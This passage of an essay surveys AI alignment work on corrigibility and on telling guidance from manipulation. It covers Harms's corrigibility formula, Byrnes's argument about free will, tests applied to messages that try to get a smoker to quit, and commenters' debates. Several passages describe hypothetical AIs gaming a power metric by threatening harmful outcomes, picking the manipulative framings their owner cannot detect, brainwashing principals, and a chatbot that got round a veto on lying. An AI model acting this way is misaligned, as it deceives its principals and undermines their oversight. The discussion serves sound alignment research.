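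Non-obstruction handles both actions correctly here, but only because each goal stays fixed while the AI talks. Suppose someone wants to attend a talk in room two, learns from the AI that the speaker is a fraud, and goes to room three instead. The AI has obstructed them if their goal was to be in room two, but helped them if it was to learn something. Someone has to decide which description of the goal is right, and that is Russell's distinction between changing a preference and updating it.

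Applying the criterion would also take an extremely detailed human model, covering what a person would do to pursue every goal in the set and how the AI would affect each attempt. Turner doesn't expect anyone to build such a model, and offers non-obstruction as a way to think about AI systems, not as a design. In practice, Turner recommends building AI that people can correct, so that they can steer it towards whatever their goal turns out to be.

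### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes in *0. CAST* (2024) that an AI's only goal should be to empower a particular person or group, its principal, to correct and control it. Harms calls this "corrigibility as singular target." Any other goal, such as curing cancer, would give the AI a reason to resist correction that interfered with that goal. Such an AI would obey a bad principal as readily as a good one, and Harms considers it extremely vulnerable to misuse. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms called the plan "extremely dangerous" and said that slowing AI down would be much wiser.

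Harms also sketched a formula, with a warning that it was surely wrong. It starts from a measure of power:

power = E[v(outcome if the person acts on v)] − E[v(outcome if the person acts on v′)]

Here v and v′ are values drawn at random from a fixed distribution. In both terms the person really has the values v′, so the AI can't raise the score just by detecting those values and must respond to what the person does.

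Harms illustrates this with Queen Alice, who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5%. If her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time, and otherwise one of the other two dishes at random, her power is about 31. If they always bring what she ordered, it is about 57. If they ignore her orders and bring what they can tell she would like, she gets pizza every day and her power is 0.

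Her power would also be 0 if an AI talked her into ordering pizza whatever her tastes, because her orders would no longer depend on them. But changing the tastes themselves needn't reduce it. Harms therefore multiplies by a second factor:

corrigibility = (power gained) × (similarity of values)

The formula compares both factors with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Similarity is 1 if the principal's values are the same as they would have been in that case, and falls towards 0 the more they differ. An AI that adds 20 points of power without changing the principal's values scores 20. One that adds 30 points but lowers similarity to 0.5 scores 15.

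This penalizes persuading someone to want less but, as Harms admits, it also penalizes a conversation about the history of philosophy that leads someone to revise their values in a way they are glad of. Worse, the AI might brainwash its principal to undo changes that its own help had caused. A reader added that the AI couldn't protect its principal from other people's propaganda, because the principal would then have different values than they would have had without the AI. Harms agreed, and suggested comparing the principal's values only with what they would be if the AI froze for a moment. Another reader proposed giving each instruction a budget of ordinary influence, so that a request to learn philosophy would permit the usual effects of learning philosophy. Harms liked the idea but worried that an AI might use the budget for a deal with a propagandist.

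In 2025 Harms reported a much more serious flaw in the power measure itself: the AI can raise its score by making the second term worse. Suppose there are two equally likely wishes, each worth 1 if the AI grants it and 0 if it grants the other. An obedient AI scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Another AI can tell whether people's actions match their real values. It obeys when they don't match and produces something worth −100 to everyone when they do. The first term becomes 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 100 = −49.5 and the second −100, so the score is 50.5. Real people usually act on their own values, so they would get −100. Deleting the second term would remove this incentive, but the AI might then pursue whatever most values favour whenever its instructions were unclear. Harms now recommends keeping the formula only as a warning, but still thinks corrigibility is the right target.

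The remaining option is training by example. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, include short stories with a verdict on each. In one, the principal asks for a pamphlet claiming that the Holocaust is a fiction, and the AI refuses and offers accurate history instead. The verdict is that the AI isn't corrigible, because it is pursuing something other than its principal's control. The AI must still be honest about its own reasoning and flaws, but it may not offer the truth instead of obeying. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* makes truthfulness a separate requirement, so truthfulness doesn't have to follow from a measure of power. That requirement rules out persuading people with lies, though a truthful AI can still influence them by choosing which truths to mention.

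A reader asked Harms how anyone could assemble examples of non-manipulation while people disagree about what manipulation is. Harms suggested starting with a few well-understood tasks, listing every form manipulation could take in them, and training the AI to be passive everywhere else.

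## Whether guidance can be told apart from manipulation

Most of these proposals depend on distinguishing good influence from bad. A path-specific tutor must be free to change what a pupil knows but not how the pupil feels about themselves. Harms penalizes every change to a person's values, for lack of a way to identify the bad ones. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, doubts that anyone can draw this distinction in a way that would constrain a very capable AI. He made the argument in a post on 11 May 2026, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. An ontology is the set of basic things and causes someone uses to understand the world.

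### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes has a particular danger in mind. Suppose an AI has two kinds of motive. It wants a certain outcome, such as as much pleasure in the world as possible, and it also wants to follow social norms and respect people's preferences. It could satisfy both by shifting the norms, a little at a time, until people approve of the outcome it wanted from the start. A precise concept of manipulation might block that route, so Byrnes went looking for one. The argument that there may be nothing to find has four steps:

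1. People's goals are partly unsettled, and others can change them. An instruction to empower someone, obey them or accept their corrections therefore achieves little if the AI may change what they want. An AI can keep its off switch from being used by disabling it or by talking its owner out of pressing it.
2. People judge whether someone was manipulated by tracing the act back to somebody's free will. If Bob lies about what a button does and his victim presses it, most people would say that the press was really Bob's doing.
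3. They picture that will as a starting point with no causes of its own. Byrnes thinks the picture comes from the way brains handle surprise. Someone watching a friend drink coffee can't predict each movement of the hand but can predict that the coffee will reach the mouth, and puts both facts down to a will inside the friend. Finding a cause behind the will then feels like a loss of freedom, as when people learn that a hormone from an empty stomach makes them want lunch.
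4. Wants do have causes, and a good human model would include them. The better an AI predicts people, the less use it has for a concept that assumes those causes away.

Such an AI would treat a person as a system that responds to pushes, much as someone balancing rocks treats the rocks. It would not consider whether it was letting the person express themselves.

People also predict one another, often well, and still manage to be helpful. Byrnes considers this objection but isn't much reassured by it. A NASA engineer can go through life with the impression that the moon follows them when they walk at night, and it does no harm because they plan trajectories with a different model. But an AI that planned with a different model of people would lose its concept of manipulation, which belongs to the old model. And people who become good at changing what others want mostly go ahead and do it, but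 give it a kinder name, such as "influence" in the title *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. Byrnes thinks that whether someone says "counsel" or "manipulation" depends partly just on whether they approve.

The argument's weak point is between its third and fourth steps. Every choice can have causes without all causes being alike. One smoker may quit because of a true statistic and another because of a false one, and an AI that could predict both perfectly would still be able to distinguish the one who had been lied to. A commenter on the post made much the same point by defining manipulation, without mentioning free will, as A telling H falsehoods or half-truths that predictably lead H to form wrong beliefs and act on them in a way that serves A. Another commenter argued that science already has a respectable notion of wanting, in which a system "controls for" something by pushing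 an error towards zero, as a thermostat does.

Byrnes replied that a muddled everyday idea can be close to a sound one, and that the discussion of free will was meant to prepare readers for the argument that followed. People expect "sock" to be definable because they are sure that socks exist, and Byrnes wanted readers to be less sure about manipulation. The free-will discussion is therefore a reason for suspicion, but the main argument is in the rest of the post, which examines the available replacements and finds none adequate. Byrnes calls this conclusion a "current guess" about a hypothetical brain-like AI and declines to say whether it applies to language models.

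### Three meanings of "coherent"

People who ask whether the line is coherent may be asking for different things:

- **Definable:** a rule can sort acts into guidance and manipulation without relying on a mistake about how people work.
- **Stable under optimization:** the rule still sorts acts correctly when a capable AI is searching for acts that the rule allows and that serve some other goal.
- **Compatible with usefulness:** an AI that obeys the rule can still teach, warn and advise.

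A rule can meet one of these demands and fail another. "Never change what anyone wants" is easy to state but would rule out most teaching. Everyday judgement allows plenty of teaching, but an AI could gradually shift that judgement. The argument about free will is about definability, while most of Byrnes's objections to the replacements are about optimization and usefulness.

### Three messages to a smoker

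Suppose that smoking kills half of all long-term smokers, and that an assistant is trying to get its user to quit. It has three options, with made-up chances of success:

- tell the user the figure when smoking comes up (5%)
- hold the figure back until the night after a friend's funeral, when its human model predicts the greatest effect (15%)
- claim that smoking kills nine in ten (25%)

Hardly anyone would object to the first, but most would object to the third. The table shows the results of seven tests for manipulation, which come from philosophers, AI researchers and the comments on Byrnes's post.

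| Does the message... | Told when it comes up | Held back for the funeral | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| bypass reason? | No | If grief does the persuading | Not strictly |
| trick the user? | No | If the timing seems accidental | Yes |
| put pressure on the user? | No | Arguably | Arguably |
| cause a false belief about smoking? | No | No | Yes |
| hide how the assistant is influencing them? | No | Yes | Yes |
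| leave them worse off? | No | Not if they quit | Not if they quit |
| make it harder to change course? | No | For a while | Until they learn the truth |

The first three tests are common philosophical accounts of manipulation, which *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) takes from a survey by the philosopher Robert Noggle. None of them works alone. A smoker who hears the invented figure may reason from it flawlessly, so the lie doesn't bypass reason. Most smokers learn nothing new from graphic pictures of diseased lungs, so the pictures do bypass reason to some extent, yet few people call them manipulative. Trickery covers the lie, but also some true statements. In one of the paper's examples, someone tries to keep a friend off a plane by telling them about recent crashes that really happened.

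Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation using four features. The system has an incentive if influencing the person raises its score in training. It has intent if it can be understood as planning how the influence will serve its objective. The influence is covert to the extent that the person is unaware of it, and harmful if the person would have been better off without it.

Of the four criteria, incentive, intent and harm do little to distinguish the three messages to the smoker. If the assistant's score depends on the smoker quitting, it has the same incentive to send each message. Its intent is also the same if it chose each message for its effect. Under Ashton's definition, which the paper discusses, a system intends a result when it had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw it and benefited from it. An assistant that mentions the true figure over breakfast may meet all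 four conditions. A smoker who quits is probably healthier whichever message led them to quit, although Carroll and colleagues note that even beneficial manipulation may harm a person's autonomy.

That leaves covertness, which separates the plain statement from the other two. Influence that people know about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. They think manipulation probably requires covertness, but they can't say exactly what a person has to know. The user at the funeral knows the figure and that an AI supplied it, but not why it came that night, and most software users know less than that. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, accept covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warn against tying the two very closely, because the proxy sometimes backfires.

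Ward, Everitt and colleagues combine two of the features and define manipulation as influence that is both intentional and covert. This suits path-specific objectives, since an AI that isn't trying to change someone's preferences lacks the intent that manipulation requires. Under this definition, the same message on the same night could be manipulation from one assistant but not from another that sent health facts on a fixed schedule and reached that date by coincidence. The user would have the same experience in both cases. A commenter on their post doubted that "covert" has any objective meaning, because nearly anything can play on somebody's emotions.

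Lawyers also have to decide whose intent counts. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several candidates: the designers' intention, the product's purpose, the user's intention, or the effects that someone could have foreseen, as in negligence law. The developers of a stop-smoking app may never have thought about funerals, but they could have foreseen that an app scored on whether users quit would look for moments of weakness.

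The last row of the table comes from work on legitimate value change. In *The Value Change Problem*, a series of posts, Nora Ammann (2023) argues that human values are malleable and that some changes to them are legitimate while others aren't. AI can therefore go wrong by causing illegitimate changes or by preventing legitimate ones. Legitimacy depends on the process of change, not on the resulting values. In one example, Elsa and Daniel both come to love jazz, but only Elsa's change is a problem. The problem lies in how she came to love it, and in particular in whether she could have changed course along the way. A smoker who gets the plain figure can check it, sleep on it and smoke again. After the funeral, the smoker will probably be able to think it over by the following week, so the timing is a mild offence if they only resolved to quit that night, and a worse one if they signed up for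 something they can't undo.

A commenter on Byrnes's post offered a more formal test of legitimacy, based on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle:

P(claim | I will later believe it with probability p) = p

Someone who trusts the process that will form their later opinion should adopt that opinion as soon as they learn what it will be. Suppose a user thinks smoking kills 30% of long-term smokers before old age, then learns that they will say 50% after talking to the assistant. They should move to 50% at once if they expect honest evidence, but stay at 30% if they expect a lie. Many people apply the same test to heroin. They know that taking it would make them want more, but they don't see that as evidence of its merits. The commenter accepted that the principle only separates trusted processes from distrusted ones, and that what makes a process deserve trust is probably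 as complicated as human values.

Byrnes had criticized the rule against changing people's values, arguing that even plain facts change what people want. Harms replied in the comments that facts mostly change plans. An AI that tells its owner a shop is closed changes where the owner goes but not what the owner values. Telling the owner harrowing stories about pigs may change how much they care about pigs, which would break the rule. Byrnes then added a note to the post saying that the criticism might have been overstated. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't help with the smoker. A smoker who already wants a long life changes only their plans when they quit, so the rule would permit all three messages, including the lie. Excluding the lie requires a separate rule about truth.

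Inventing the figure is therefore fairly easy to condemn without relying on mistaken ideas about free will. The timed message is harder because the tests give conflicting results, and choosing between them requires a moral judgement about what people are entitled to know about the influences on them. Such borderline cases don't make the concept of manipulation incoherent, since many workable concepts, such as negligence, have them too.

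### Rules that an AI has a reason to get around

A vague boundary between guidance and manipulation does more harm when an AI is searching for the most effective way to influence someone. If the assistant in the example were scored only on whether the user quits, it would invent a figure. If a rule prohibited false statements, it would wait until the funeral to make its case. Each new rule would lead it to the most effective tactic still allowed.

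Several commenters thought the person's own judgement could fill the gaps. One said that people consent to therapy and coaching, and that influence they have agreed to in advance is guidance. Another replied that, even outside cults, a fair number of people consent and later feel that their coach or therapist manipulated them. People who consent are predicting that they will welcome the changes, not agreeing to whatever the therapist might do.

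A longer exchange concerned an AI that follows instructions but slightly prefers a future full of pink ponies. One commenter would tell it not to do anything they would consider manipulation, and to report borderline cases. The AI might then admit that it keeps describing futures in ways that make ponies sound wonderful, and the commenter could tell it to stop. The commenter thought that if an honest AI still persuaded them to want ponies, they probably liked ponies.

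The other commenter rejected this. An AI told to avoid whatever its owner would call manipulation will look for the most effective influence that its owner wouldn't call manipulation, and an outside observer might be appalled by what it finds. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI can choose among 10,000 ways of presenting the future. Of these, 9,000 are honest and persuade the owner at most 30% of the time, while 1,000 are manipulative and work 80% of the time. The owner would recognize 99% of the manipulative ones, leaving 10 undetected. If the AI picked at random from the presentations its owner wouldn't call manipulative, it would choose a manipulative one about once in 900 times, but if it picks the most effective, it will choose a manipulative one every time.

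The first commenter thought this described the wrong AI. One that sincerely wanted not to manipulate its owner would use all its intelligence to apply the owner's standard, and it would have to fool itself to get around that standard. The second replied that the AI could act before the standard was applied, by making sure that the owner never asked the awkward question or that somebody else asked it, or by committing in advance to a course that it could honestly describe in reassuring terms.

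They differ mainly over whether avoiding manipulation is the AI's goal or a constraint on how it pursues some other goal. The numbers above are based on a constraint. The available experiments are small and mostly test constraints too, and their results don't favour that approach. The booking chatbot, for example, got around the veto on its lies. Nobody has shown how to make an AI sincerely aim to avoid manipulation, and the first commenter agreed that this would not happen automatically.

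Byrnes also distrusts people's own standards because those standards change. Someone who has been brainwashed is by definition glad of it afterwards, so the judgement has to be made beforehand. But an AI that works within a culture for decades will already have influenced the standards people use to make that earlier judgement.

A standard that the AI can't influence would solve this. Byrnes considers using the conclusions a person would reach alone, with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. The AI would be guiding the person if it moved them towards those conclusions and manipulating them if it moved them away. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering but has doubts. A person given infinite time might go mad or reach conclusions nobody would welcome, and an AI aiming for those conclusions might refuse correction today. Byrnes also has no idea how to train a brain-like AI to aim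 for something so abstract. A commenter doubted that the standard exists, since people have contradictory desires that may not become coherent however long they think.

Another commenter described a variant from the non-profit Alignment Research Center. The AI takes an action only if the person's future selves would approve of it on balance, including the selves that would result from each of the AI's other possible actions. Suppose an advertisement is so persuasive that anyone who sees it wants the world turned into paperclips. The self who saw it would approve, but the selves in all the other futures could ask an honest AI what the advertisement would have led to and would object, so the AI doesn't show it.

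The method is less clear when the futures divide evenly. Suppose one experience would raise how much a person cares about cats, relative to dogs, by 1 unit, and nothing would lower it. If the futures with and without the experience count equally, the person's settled view is a rise of 0.5. If the experience is strange and elaborate, its futures might count for less, and the answer would be closer to 0. Somebody has to set these weights. ParetoUD avoided them, but it often led to inaction. The commenter was unsure of the details but expected this scheme to fail too if only humans ever did the judging and the AI became capable enough.

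John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued that a stable rule must exist even though nobody knows it. A general intelligence solves hard problems by splitting them into smaller ones and handing these to parts of itself. A part could often do better on its own subproblem by taking over other parts and making them work on it too, but a mind whose parts did this would never finish anything complicated. So any very capable AI must contain some way for its parts to use one another without manipulating one another. Wentworth guesses that there is a natural way to do this and that people might learn to describe it.

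Byrnes doubted that minds have parts in this sense. Someone drying a wool sweater only to look nice for an evening out doesn't shrink it in a hot dryer, because looking nice stays at the back of their mind. Wentworth answered that people lose sight of the larger goal all the time. Byrnes agreed, but said that they notice the failure later and learn from it. For AI, this suggested only that it should keep its supervisor's wishes in mind and learn from its lapses, which many people already regard as the default plan.

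A third commenter thought there was still something to explain. People who need to buy food will tie a string round a finger to remind themselves, but they don't consider making themselves vomit so that they will be hungrier and buy more. They steer their later selves by some methods and not others, without consulting a definition. This is hard to apply to AI because a person's earlier and later selves share a body and will both suffer if one abuses the other, while an assistant and its user needn't have anything like that in common. Wentworth admitted that the argument doesn't specify a concrete rule, so even if it is right, designers can't implement it yet.

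### Caring whether someone understands

Designers could remove an AI's reason to manipulate people by making it indifferent to what they conclude. It would supply relevant information and have no preference about what they did with it. It would tell the smoker the true figure when the subject came up, and would have no reason to wait for a funeral or to invent anything.

Byrnes thinks this idea has merit because it fits people's intuitions about manipulation well, but rejects it as useless for the most important job. Byrnes wants advanced AI to discover surprising truths, especially about the dangers of AI itself, and explain them to people who may not want to hear them. To explain something new and counterintuitive, the explainer has to notice where listeners are confused, think of a better example and try again, like a "disagreeable nerd" who can't leave a misunderstanding alone. An AI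 that didn't care about the conversation's outcome would do this badly. But an AI that does care chooses its words for their effect on what listeners believe, which in turn shapes what they want.

A commenter suggested separating understanding from agreement. The AI would try to make sure that people fully grasped the evidence and arguments, then leave the conclusion to them. If someone understood an argument and still dismissed it out of prejudice, the AI wouldn't try to work around the prejudice. This is the best answer to Byrnes in the thread, because it lets the AI explain patiently and rules out only the final push for agreement. It also handles the timed message sensibly, since the assistant could wait until the user was able to concentrate but would gain nothing by waiting until they were frightened.

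An AI rewarded for helping people understand an argument may still have an incentive to persuade them, depending on how its designers measure understanding. Suppose a grader passes 90% of the people who end up agreeing with the argument but only 60% of those who don't, although both groups understand it equally well. If each pass earns one point, the AI gains an average of 0.3 points for each person it persuades. Graders who find an argument convincing are likely to be biased in this way, because they find it hard to believe that anyone could understand a good argument and still reject it.

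The AI may also be wrong. Another commenter observed that people who believe in conspiracy theories are as keen for others to understand as Byrnes's nerd is, and feel just as well-intentioned. The AI can't tell from its confidence whether it is right, so somebody else has to be able to check the facts.

The commenter also suggested allowing some influence but requiring that it be open. An AI helping to write the rules for its successors could answer questions without planning how its answers would change the result. If it thought the drafters were about to make a mistake, it would leave a note explaining why rather than slant its wording to bring about a different draft. The commenter conceded that this would make the AI somewhat less helpful, as Byrnes feared, but thought that answering people's questions well would still achieve a great deal. In the smoking case, the assistant could tell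 its user that it hoped they would quit, and that it was bringing up the figure that night because of the funeral. The user might be annoyed, but they would know what the assistant was doing and could tell it to stop.

People also ask for some kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of students who use a system that chooses the order of their maths exercises. These students can give fairly full consent, because they know roughly what learning maths will do to them and a teacher can check whether they have learned it. Someone who asks an AI what to care about can't know in advance what they are agreeing to, and nobody has an answer key to check the result against.
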